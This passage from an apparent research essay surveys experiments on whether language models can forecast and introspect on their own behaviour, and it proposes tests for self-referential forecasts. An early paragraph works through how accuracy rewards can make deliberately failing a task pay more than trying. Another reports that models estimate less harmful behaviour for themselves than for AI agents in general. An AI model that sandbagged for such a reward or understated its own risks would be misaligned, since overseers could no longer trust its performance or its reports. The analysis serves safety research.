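Training can improve the ranking as well. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model on simulated household tasks. At each step the model stated its confidence that it would eventually succeed, and training rewarded a small squared error in that confidence. Its average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It learned mainly to recognise which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same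 task.

Rewarding accurate forecasts can also reward deliberate failure, because failure is easy to predict. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability q when it tries, and reports q. If success earns 1 point and accuracy earns 1 minus the squared error, the agent expects q + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + q² points from trying. Failing on purpose and predicting it earns exactly 1, so trying is better whenever q is above 0. Hathidara's live training used roughly these weights. If accuracy counted double, an agent with q = 0.3 would expect 1.88 points from trying and 2 from failing on purpose.

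### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders do

A model could forecast its success just by knowing which tasks are hard for AI systems in general. To test for self-knowledge, researchers therefore compare the model with an outsider that has the same information. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained two models on records of the first model's behaviour, and the first predicted that behaviour better than the second did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the first model may have used information unavailable to an outsider, but point out that it could just have been simulating its own answer.

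Later results conflict with earlier ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with two models of about eight billion parameters, training each to predict its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other model predicted its own. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a question, and that larger models were not consistently better.

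The broadest test is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, who used 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for questions in different subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship:

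| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

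A designer would therefore learn more about how a model will behave by testing other models than by asking the model itself. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a lower estimate of harmful behaviour, about 15 percentage points below its estimate for AI agents in general.

Other experiments do find an advantage. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict things like the fifth word of an answer they had not yet written, and on average the models predicted themselves better than other models could. This comparison is weaker than Binder's because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanation of its answer than when given an explanation from a different model that had given the same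 answer.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choices were. This resembles how Self-AIXI plans, but the question may just have prompted a more careful first answer. In another model, they found that asking for a self-prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

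So far, the advantage appears mainly when models predict particular answers. Designers usually care more about general tendencies, and there Blandfort and Pawar found that models' accounts of themselves fit their own behaviour hardly better than they fit other models' behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on their own records. This improved some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before the training. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but this repeated revision is not guaranteed to settle on an accurate self-model, because each round could change the behaviour as much as the last.

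### Reports of internal states

The introspection principle seems easy to satisfy for a program that stores its probabilities, but a language model has no stored entry for its confidence. It produces a number when asked, and researchers disagree about how much these reports reflect what happens inside the model.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by altering a model's internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "poetry" produced, subtracted the average pattern for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

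A report of an injected thought is therefore much more informative than a missing report. If half of all trials included an injection, a missing report would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. A designer could not rely on a missing report as evidence that the model's internal state was normal.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even the positive reports are about internal states. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection was the only unusual event. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nothing was injected. Four models with downloadable weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference between prompting and injection. The models may have detected that something was odd without detecting what it was. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the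 Claude models that Lindsey used.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well as the models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) instead trains models to report simple internal signals, but leaves open whether an untrained model has any access to its own internal states that an outsider lacks.

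Models' stated probabilities are also often incoherent. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that these probabilities violate basic axioms of probability theory. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers a probability near 0 when the prompt attributed them to the user, but up to 60% when it presented them as the model's own.

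Current models are neither fully coherent nor fully introspective, so the impossibility proof for π does not apply to them. They are still vulnerable to someone like Alice's boss, who only needs to read the number a model gives and act on it.

### Copies, opponents and circular statements

A machine facing a self-defeating forecast can sometimes escape by randomising, as players do in Matching Pennies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studied language models in a version of that game with unequal payoffs. The models chose the wrong probabilities, and their choices were predictable. After relatively few observations, an opponent could earn more than it would in equilibrium, and it could use what it had learned against other users of the same model. When given a randomising tool, the models chose unpredictably but still used the wrong probabilities. A designer who relies on randomising should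 therefore supply the probability as well as the random numbers.

Meulemans and colleagues predict that similar agents will treat their own choices as evidence about each other, and experiments with copies bear on this prediction. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two agents agree on decision puzzles, including a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), telling models they faced an identical copy made them look more often for an answer that would stand out to both players, but the rise in agreement was not statistically significant. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which copies cannot communicate or learn from earlier rounds and must score better than they would by randomising independently in equilibrium.

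The closest experiment to a test of the paradoxes themselves concerns truth, not probability. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gave four models sets of statements that refer to one another in a circle but have exactly one consistent solution. Here is a small set of this kind:

- Ann says that Ben's statement is false.
- Ben says that both statements are true.

Trying the cases settles both statements. If Ben's statement were true, Ann's would also be true, which would make Ben's false. So Ben's is false and Ann's is true. Following the references never settles either statement, because each leads back to Ben's.

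Models called such sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than matching sets without the circle. Kripke's least fixed point also works step by step, so it would leave Ann's and Ben's statements undecided, but it would not call them contradictory. The models mistook statements that can't be settled step by step for statements that have no solution. The logicians' theories distinguish the two precisely, which is some evidence that those theories can help, if only by helping developers choose which errors to test for.

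### When the forecast changes the result

No published experiment seems to have told a model that its stated probability would decide the outcome and then asked for that probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) asked how a predictive model would handle self-reference, and warned that it might look for self-fulfilling predictions. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data could first encounter the problem after deployment, when its predictions begin to influence events.

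Good average calibration would reveal little about such cases. If one forecast in a hundred resembles π and is wrong by 1/2, it adds only 0.005 to the average error, which a developer would hardly notice. Even a test made up entirely of such cases could hide the errors. Suppose a model answers 49% half the time and 51% the other half, and the event always follows an answer of 49% and never follows 51%. The event then happens half the time, so a developer who groups all forecasts between 45% and 55% would find perfect calibration.

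Rules for when agents get human help could also make these cases common. Kaddour and colleagues suggest sending work to human reviewers when an agent's estimate of success is low, and Hathidara wants agents to hand over to a person in the same situation. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a person's help, and it gets help whenever it reports a chance of success below 50%. If it reports less than 50%, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if it reports 50% or more, it succeeds 20% of the time. No forecast is accurate, so a sensible safety rule has put the agent in Alice's position.

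The usual correction for overconfidence would make this worse. If forecasts of 20% have gone with success rates of 90%, a formula fitted to the agent's record would raise those forecasts toward 90%. The agent would then no longer get the help that had made it succeed. The developer should instead ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of success without help.

Of the three dismissive claims, the experiments best support the one that formal semantics does not help, at least with the errors that are now largest. Overconfidence of 30 to 50 percentage points is an ordinary fault that developers can reduce with standard statistics and training. The other two claims, that the paradoxes do not arise and that they do no harm, remain almost untested because these experiments prevent the forecast from determining the result.

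### An experiment with feedback

A direct test would be cheap. The experimenter tells a model that a computer will produce an event according to a known rule, and asks for the event's probability, p. Four rules cover the main cases:

| Rule | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| The event has a 30% chance, whatever the model answers | 30% |
| The event's chance is 0.9 − 0.5p | 60% |
| The event happens if and only if p is below 1/2 | None |
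| The event happens if and only if p is at least 1/2 | 0% and 100% |

The model may answer with a number, a range, several numbers, or a statement that no number is accurate. Since answers vary between runs, the experimenter should ask each question a few hundred times and record every answer. The score should be the gap between a stated probability and the chance it produces, which the experimenter can calculate exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that expected squared error can reward inaccurate answers, so it would be a poor choice.

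Three comparisons would show where a failure comes from. In the first, the model solves x = 0.9 − 0.5x as a bare equation, which tests only its algebra. In the second, the rule refers to another model's forecast. In the third, the rule appears in the middle of a long document about how the system works, and the model has to notice that the rule applies to its own answer. A model that solves the equation but answers 90% when the rule is about itself is failing at self-reference rather than mathematics.

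The experimenter should then show the model its answer and ask again. Under the second rule, an answer of 60% should not change. Under the third, a model might swing between high and low numbers, stay near 1/2, or report that no number will work. Having the model bet on the event after each answer would show whether it can use what it has worked out.

A more realistic version would use the coding agent and its rule about human help. The experimenter would measure success with and without help on a few hundred tasks, explain the rule to the agent, and compare its overall forecasts with its forecasts for each case separately.

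If ordinary models handled all four rules, even when the rule was surrounded by other text in a document, designers would have good reason to think that general training is enough. If the models failed, the next step would be to train them on the first two rules and test them on the last two. Success on that test would still favour the dismissive view, because the models would have learned to recognise a forecast with no accurate value without seeing an example.
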